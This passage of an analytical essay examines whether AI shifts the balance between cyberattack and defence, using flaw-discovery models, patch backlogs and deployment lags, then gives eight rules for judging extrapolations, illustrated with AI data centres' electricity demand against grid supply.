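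These counts don't measure harm, since a flaw may expose a single shop's website or, if it is in a popular product, thousands of organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. Any increase in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders are detecting more of them.

### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

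In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides search harder for flaws. Suppose a system contains $N$ flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find $A$ of them and the defender's is enough to find $D$, each at random, and the defender removes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}.$$

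The first factor is what the attacker finds, and the second is the fraction the defender has missed. The table gives the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. Effort doubles with each row.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. As they keep searching, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them. If AI doubles both sides' effort at regular intervals, the attacker's advantage peaks one doubling before it disappears.

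The sudden end depends on each side finding flaws at a constant rate until none are left. If searchers instead keep finding flaws they already know, each doubling of effort squares the fraction they miss. The attacker's 2.5 flaws then fall to 1.9, 0.6 and 0.04 over three doublings. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns of this kind don't change the basic pattern.

A weaker defender makes the dangerous period worse and longer. A defender with a quarter of the attacker's effort has found only a quarter of the flaws when the attacker has found all ten, so the attacker alone knows about 7.5 of them. The defender needs two more doublings to catch up.

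Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that nobody adds flaws during the contest. Real programmers write new code every day, and a simple model of that is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = b - cV,$$

where $V$ is the number of flaws in the software, $b$ is the number that new code adds each year, and $c$ is the rate at which defenders find and remove existing ones. The stock settles at $b/c$. With 1,000 new flaws a year and a removal rate of 0.5, it settles at 2,000. If AI triples the amount of code and the code is no cleaner, the stock climbs towards 6,000 unless the removal rate triples too.

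The outlook is worse if maintainers can fix only a certain number of flaws a year, however many they know about. With 3,000 new flaws and 1,000 repairs a year, the stock of unfixed flaws grows by 2,000 every year indefinitely. The rate-mismatch argument assumes this case. If the total number of flaws were finite, the same 1,000 repairs a year would eventually fix them all.

The finite model fits old, stable programs better than software in active development, where programmers keep adding new flaws. Many of these are mistakes that have been familiar for decades. Talos reports that three such kinds of mistake still accounted for roughly 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. AI could keep more of them out of released software, because a company can search its own code before attackers can see it. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found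 a large majority of flaws, and found them faster than new ones were introduced.

### Exponential attacks against a few more defences

An attacker who finds a flaw often still has other defences to get past. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker needs only one path into a system but must complete every step on it. People who expect attackers to win usually stress the number of paths. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much the steps help defenders.

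Suppose a system has $n$ independent layers of defence and each fails against a given attack with probability $p$. An attack gets through all of them with probability $p^n$, so the chance that at least one of $N$ attacks succeeds is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N \approx N p^n.$$

If each layer of defence fails with probability $p$, every added layer multiplies the number of attacks needed for a given chance of a breach by $1/p$. When each layer fails 43% of the time, ten layers hold the chance of a breach to one in 1,000 against five attacks. Holding it there against five million attacks takes about 16 more layers. An exponentially growing threat therefore requires only a linearly growing defence, which contradicts the usual conclusion of a rate-mismatch argument.

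The result depends heavily on $p$. If better AI raises each layer's failure rate from 43% to 65%, the defender needs roughly twice as many layers to stop the same number of attacks. The layers also have to be independent, so two products that share a flaw count as one layer.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they break a layer, it stays broken. Each extra layer then adds to the number of attempts an attacker needs instead of multiplying it, and the defence works only if somebody notices the attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 tries to break, and every try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance that any attacker gets through all the layers is below 5%, and it falls to about one in 100 million if the detection rate doubles.

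These models are simplified, as Lohn says, and many small organisations have far fewer than 15 working layers. But the models show that the argument needs a claim about the quality of attacks, because an increase in their number, though easy to achieve, is not decisive on its own against a layered defence.

### From a report to a repair

Microsoft's record contradicts the slowness premise. In October 2025 it issued fixes for 195 flaws, counting those in other companies' products. ZDI's *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) called this Microsoft's largest monthly release ever. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July 2026, 400 for August and 974 for September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) puts the October number above 1,400. That is about seven times as many as a year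 earlier. Microsoft has money, staff and full control of its own code.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and copy, often depends on a few volunteers to maintain it. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used its Claude models to look for flaws in critical software, much of it open source. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck review of the project's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

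The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the discrepancy to this difference in definition and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Openwall (2026) hosts a message containing an earlier copy of Anthropic's figures, which lets readers track the backlog over time.

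| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled, so the table can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. Each month, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws and received about 640 new reports. At that pace, the existing backlog alone would take almost four years to clear. If maintainers worked through the reports in order, in November they were still fixing flaws reported before 22 May, a lag of more than five months.

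Many of the reports may not deserve a quick response. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But sorting the serious reports from the rest takes up the same people's time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche".

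Anthropic has the same shortage of people. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, finding 94% of those to be real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free scans, and by November the company had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, which gets the reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to do the checking. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it controls both the code and the staff.

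AI can also write repairs, but somebody has to test them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of spring 2026 repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six cases were deliberately hard, so they are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. But a maintainer who has to study a repair before trusting it saves only part of the work.

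### From a repair to an installed update

A fix protects users only once they install it. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in attacks mainly to flaws that vendors had already disclosed and fixed, and think AI may be helping attackers to exploit them sooner. If so, each published fix gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users install the update, and a month with 1,400 fixes gives them many such chances. By Amdahl's law, the time users need to test and install fixes limits the total speedup, even if an AI writes the fixes instantly.

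Hospitals and power companies can't install updates the moment they arrive, because an update that stops a machine may do more damage than the flaw it fixes. Attackers don't have this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors also find it hard to adopt AI tools, because there are no standard methods for assuring the tools' quality.

Rushed patching can cause outages. In one week of November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials did not attribute the others to patching, and the government and the companies saw no evidence of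 a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. One confirmed case isn't enough to tell how common such failures are. But if one update in 100 disrupts something, an organisation that goes from 100 updates a year to 700 should expect seven disruptions instead of one. ZDI had already worried in 2025 that bad updates would make more people afraid to install updates.

Organisations can reduce their urgent work by choosing which flaws to fix first. If they knew in advance which 1.4% of flaws attackers would use, they could postpone the rest and cut that work about 70-fold. A US government directive takes this approach and recommends repairs within as little as three days when there is evidence of attacks or the flaw is especially dangerous. But prediction is imperfect, and for 23% of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in early 2026, the first known attack came on or before the day the flaw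 was published.

Maintainers will also have less time to write fixes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens their deadline from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, after which the company publishes a serious flaw. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, other models increasingly will too. This is consistent with VulnCheck's figures, in which findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, although a delayed update to the ledger could explain part of the jump.

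In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender knows about it, so defenders benefit when they and attackers find the same flaws. In practice, a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. This overlap therefore helps owners who repair quickly and hurts those with a five-month backlog, because attackers will probably find many of the same flaws before the owners fix them.

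### How fast AI is getting better at hacking

On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, AI models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest practice network the UK AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the network contained no planted flaw, and that the centre now advises organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

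Progress on these tests has been very fast, but they can't show that it is exponential, because CyberGym scores stop at 100% and a solved network gives only one data point. For defenders, the exact shape of the curve matters less than how soon attackers can freely use the same abilities. The AI Security Institute found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

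This gap is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, and it is now about as long as the lag in Anthropic's ledger. Criminals can get access to closed models too, but the owners can at least watch for misuse and block it. Once a downloadable model can find the same flaws, anyone can search for them unobserved, and many of the projects that received a report will not yet have released a fix.

### Which systems, and for how long

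A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that attack and defence can be meaningfully compared only for specific operations between specific opponents. The evidence from 2026 supports this, because the slowest step differs greatly between kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Slowest step | When the rate-mismatch argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| Online services that one large company writes and runs | Testing | Briefly, if at all |
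| Commercial software that customers update themselves | Installation | Between the release of each fix and its installation |
| Open-source projects with few maintainers | Checking reports and writing fixes | Now, and until the backlog shrinks |
| Hospitals, factories and power grids | Testing and installation | For years |
| Devices and programs that nobody maintains | There are no repairs | Until the owner replaces or disconnects them |

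For well-maintained software, the danger should be greatest in the next few years, while AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. After that, the danger depends on new code. If companies search their code thoroughly before releasing it, attackers will have less to find than they did before AI. But if AI-written code adds flaws faster than anyone removes them, the dangerous period won't end by itself.

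Faster repair by AI doesn't help unmaintained systems, such as a router whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago. Nobody is adding flaws to these systems, so the number of flaws is finite, but nobody is fixing them either. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the attacker then gets every flaw it can find. The US government has issued a separate directive on such devices at the edge of its networks, where they face the internet. Replacing them takes money and planning, and AI has so far done little to speed up either.

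## Rules for deciding when to trust an extrapolation

A rate-mismatch argument about computer security can be right for an abandoned router and wrong for a large company's own servers. Eight rules help to tell such cases apart before anyone knows the outcome. This section illustrates them with a new example, the claim that AI's demand for electricity will outrun the grid. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) quotes several alarmed headlines, including "Amid explosive demand, America is running out of power." Robb (2026), who heads the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the watchdog for the US and Canadian grids, testified in March that 13 of its 23 areas face challenges in securing enough power over the next decade.

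### 1. Write down both quantities with units

One quantity can overtake another only if both are measured in the same unit, and growth that looks fast in one unit may be modest in another.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A grid operator can't use that figure directly, because it measures calculations instead of watts, and new sales instead of all the chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 gives 1.8-fold yearly growth in the power that new chips need, or a doubling every 14 months. The power requirements of AI data centres as a whole have roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

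Supply figures need the same care. US developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But 51% of the planned capacity is solar, which produces nothing after dark, and 28% is batteries, which typically run down after a few hours. The most important measure is how much power is available at peak demand. For summer 2026, Utility Dive reports that NERC counted 58 GW of new summer capacity, while GridBeyond's *US to have adequate resources to meet normal summer peak demand* puts the growth in peak demand at just over 11 GW. By that comparison, supply grew about five times as much as demand.

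### 2. Say whether harm follows the ratio, the difference or a threshold

AI's share of US electricity use, only a few per cent, is a poor guide to the risk of blackouts. People lose power when demand exceeds supply in one place at one time, so the harm begins at a threshold. A region that is slightly short of power on one August evening has to cut some customers off, even if it has plenty to spare in April.

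National totals can therefore hide a local problem. PJM runs the grid in a region with many data centres, stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case for 2030, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what its planning standard allows. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but a surplus in Texas would do little to prevent such shortages.

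Electricity prices rise gradually as spare capacity shrinks, so they can do harm long before a blackout. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. Some analysts blame faulty demand forecasts instead. Even so, the evidence that AI is making electricity more expensive in one region is stronger than the evidence that it will cause blackouts across the country.

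### 3. Count the doublings

The 1960 forecast of infinite population seemed cautious because it extended the trend by relatively few years, but reaching infinity would have taken infinitely many doublings. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by counting the doublings between the latest data and their conclusion, then comparing that number with the doublings already observed.

By mid-2026, the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales reported by Epoch AI had lasted two and a half years, or a little over three doublings. Extending the trend to the end of 2030 would require six more doublings.

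Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW worldwide. If that doubled every year, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030. NERC expected demand for all purposes across its whole territory to peak at about 865 GW this summer. Yearly doubling will almost certainly stop before the end of 2030.

Ostrovsky writes that if the trend continues, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, but that figure implies much slower growth than the trend. If the United States had between half and three-quarters of the 30 GW, it started with 15 to 22 GW and needs only two or three doublings to reach 100 GW. With yearly doubling, US data centres would pass that level in 2028. The forecast is therefore more modest than it sounds, and someone who accepts it has already assumed that growth will slow.

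### 4. Name the process that drives the trend and the inputs it uses up

If people know what causes a trend, they can check whether that cause is likely to last. AI's electricity use grows because companies expect new data centres to earn more than they cost, and continued growth takes more and more money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. US investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4%. Three more doublings would bring it to about 11%, and investors would be unlikely to fund that unless AI's revenues also grew enormously.

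The trend also uses up electricity. Data centres can't draw power that isn't available, so much of the demand that exceeds supply ends up in a queue. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reports an Ascend Analytics estimate that more than 80% of the large new customers seeking a connection in Texas won't have matching generation by 2030. It is more sensible to expect the lack of supply to limit the growth in demand, as the article's headline says, than to count every request as future consumption and predict an enormous shortfall.

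Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. This adds to the demand for gas and can pollute the air nearby, but it puts less strain on the grid.

### 5. Ask what would make the slow side respond, and with what lag

Malthus wrongly assumed that farmers could never do much better than they had so far. A year ago, it would have been easy to make the same mistake about the electric grid. For the winter of 2025–26, NERC expected peak demand to rise by 20 GW and the resources to meet it by only 9.4 GW, according to EUCI's *Electric grids set to weather the winter*. Anyone who extended both figures would have predicted that the grid would fall about another 10 GW behind every winter.

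Instead, the outlook for this winter "has improved", according to a statement by Robb quoted in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026). It improved even though demand is rising in 21 of NERC's 23 regions. The number of areas at risk in summer also fell, from six in 2025 to four in 2026. *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* credits new solar panels and batteries with lowering the summer risk in three central regions, including most of Texas.

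One better year doesn't show how long the lag is, because developers had probably planned many of these projects before the latest forecasts of AI demand. NRECA's *NERC* also quotes NERC's John Moura warning against concluding that "overall reliability risk is declining". Companies can build the largest AI data centres in under two years, faster than many regions can approve and build power lines. If AI's demand for power doubles yearly and planners match it two years late, the response-lag formula implies that they will have provided for only a quarter of it.

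New rules about when data centres may draw power could help sooner than new power plants. Ostrovsky writes that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid would have room for another 76 GW. That cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The technical obstacles are serious, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. In an emergency, though, grid operators can already ask the Department of Energy for authority to make large customers switch to backup generators.

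### 6. Do not claim a slowdown without a mechanism or a date

Growth in chip sales fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI links the 2023 figure to a surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Nvidia met with its new H100 chip. The end of that surge may look like the start of a plateau on a chart, but it does not imply that the slower growth since then will end too.

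Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing since 2024, though they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July. A lull is the kind of mechanism Alexander asks for, and it is easy to check. If it is the cause, growth should recover once Rubin sales appear in Nvidia's accounts. If growth is still slowing at the end of 2027, a shortage of money or power will be a more likely cause.

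Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which counts against a general decline. One quarter from one supplier is weak evidence, but a forecaster who sees a plateau should be able to explain the doubling.

### 7. Test the method on held-out past data against a damped trend

A hindcast tests an extrapolation method by applying it to earlier data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The same test should be run on a damped trend, which assumes that growth gradually slows, for comparison. If the method would have failed in the past, relying on it now requires a good reason.

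Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2024 had extended the previous year's sixfold growth in chip sales.

| Forecast made at the start of 2024 | Growth in quarterly sales by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Sixfold growth every year | 88-fold |
| Damped: doublings per year fall by 20% each year | 21-fold |
| Epoch AI's estimated trend | 10-fold |

The undamped forecast is too high by a factor of nine, and the damped one by a factor of two. The test starts from an exceptional year, which unfairly favors any method that assumes growth will fade, but it still gives a realistic idea of how wrong a forecast from one year's growth can be.

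Official forecasts of electricity demand deserve the same scrutiny. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in peak demand rose from 55 GW in 2022 to 80, 132 and then 224 GW in 2025, according to its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. The latest forecast requires average growth of 22 GW a year, but NERC's summer peak rose by less than 8 GW a year between 2023 and 2026, from about 842 GW to 865 GW. The latest forecast could therefore be too high, even though the repeated upward revisions might suggest that it is too low. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that such forecasts can overestimate demand, and that NERC leaves out some generation that is likely to be connected.

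NERC has also been too optimistic about supply. Utility Dive reports that new capacity fell short of NERC's projections two years running. With errors in both the supply and demand forecasts, a precise date for the crossing deserves little trust.

### 8. State in advance what would count against the claim, and by what date

Without this rule, someone who predicts blackouts that never come can always say that the warning prevented them.

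New York's grid operator sets a good example by giving both an amount and a date. It expects the state to be short by about 225 megawatts from 2033 and 1,850 megawatts by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). But the forecast is meant to get somebody to build more supply, and if that happens the forecast will be wrong. A fair test of the electricity claim should therefore also count responses that prevent a blackout, such as refusing to connect new data centres, and both sides should commit to the test.

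| Claim | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI's power needs double every year | All the AI chips sold need less than 60 GW, half of what yearly doubling predicts | End of 2027 |
| Data centres will leave PJM short of power | PJM keeps its reserves above NERC's reference level without turning data centres away | End of 2029 |
| Supply will keep up in every region | Some region cuts customers off on more than one day in a year because it lacks generation | End of 2030 |

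The first test is demanding enough to be useful. RAND earlier projected that AI data centres would need 68 GW by 2027, just above the 60 GW limit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats that projection. The second test follows NERC's assessment that PJM's reserves will fall below the reference level from 2029.

On present evidence, the claim that AI's demand for electricity will outgrow supply across the whole US grid is too strong. Ostrovsky thinks supply will "probably" keep up, mainly because electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. A shortage in PJM around 2030 is plausible. But since data centres need permission to connect, AI's demand is more likely to cause waiting lists and higher prices than widespread blackouts.

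### When weak evidence is enough to prepare

An extrapolation can be too weak to predict an outcome but strong enough to justify preparing for it. Suppose a region has a 10% chance of a power shortage that would cost its people and businesses $5 billion. For $200 million, the grid operator can equip data centres to cut their consumption at peak times, which would prevent 80% of the loss. The expected saving is $400 million, twice what the preparation costs.

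The operator could also wait a year, by which time it will know for certain whether the shortage is coming. Starting the same programme then would prevent only 30% of the loss.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 10% × $5 billion | $500 million |
| Wait a year, then prepare if necessary | 10% × ($200 million + $3.5 billion) | $370 million |
| Prepare now | $200 million + 10% × $1 billion | $300 million |

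A forecaster should say that the shortage probably won't happen, and the operator should prepare for it anyway. If $C$ is the cost of preparing, $L$ the loss and $e$ the fraction of the loss that preparation prevents, preparing now is better than never preparing when the probability of the shortage is greater than

$$\frac{C}{eL} = \frac{0.2}{0.8 \times 5} = 5\%.$$

The cost of delay matters too. If a programme that started a year late could still prevent 60% of the loss, waiting would have an expected cost of $220 million and would be the best choice. More expensive preparations also need stronger evidence. If the operator spent $2 billion on power plants to prevent the same 80% of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 50% to justify the spending, not counting the value of the electricity the plants would otherwise sell.

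Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of artificial general intelligence in this way. They point out that defence planners work out how to respond to an attack without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. They also advise governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI systems that complete weeks-long software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Setting such a trigger takes almost no effort and shortens the response lag, because officials discuss what the evidence would mean before it arrives.

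Critics can object that this reasoning would justify any alarm, because the larger the imagined disaster, the less evidence someone seems to need to raise it. For example, someone who asserts a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 quadrillion loss can demand $10 billion to prevent it, and nobody can prove that the chance is really one in a billion.

But the probability of the loss also needs some evidence behind it, such as a measured trend and a known mechanism, and the proposed measure has to work. If $e$ is close to zero, even an enormous loss doesn't justify the expense. Preparation can also do harm, as when households spend decades paying for power plants meant for data centres that nobody built. And governments have limited budgets. Spending $200 million on each of a thousand alarms would cost $200 billion, so a precaution has to be better than the other uses of the money. A precaution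 based on an invented probability does badly in that comparison, because anyone can invent an equally small chance that the precaution itself will cause the disaster.

This reply is more convincing for power shortages than for human extinction. When the possible loss is that large, even a small probability based on thin evidence can dominate the calculation, and people who disagree about the probability will reach opposite conclusions. They can still agree on precautions that have few drawbacks, such as making AI companies report serious incidents. A long halt to AI development is harder to justify on weak evidence, because it could delay new medicines and would be very hard to enforce. Its supporters need to show that the danger is likely enough to outweigh those drawbacks and that a halt would reduce the danger.
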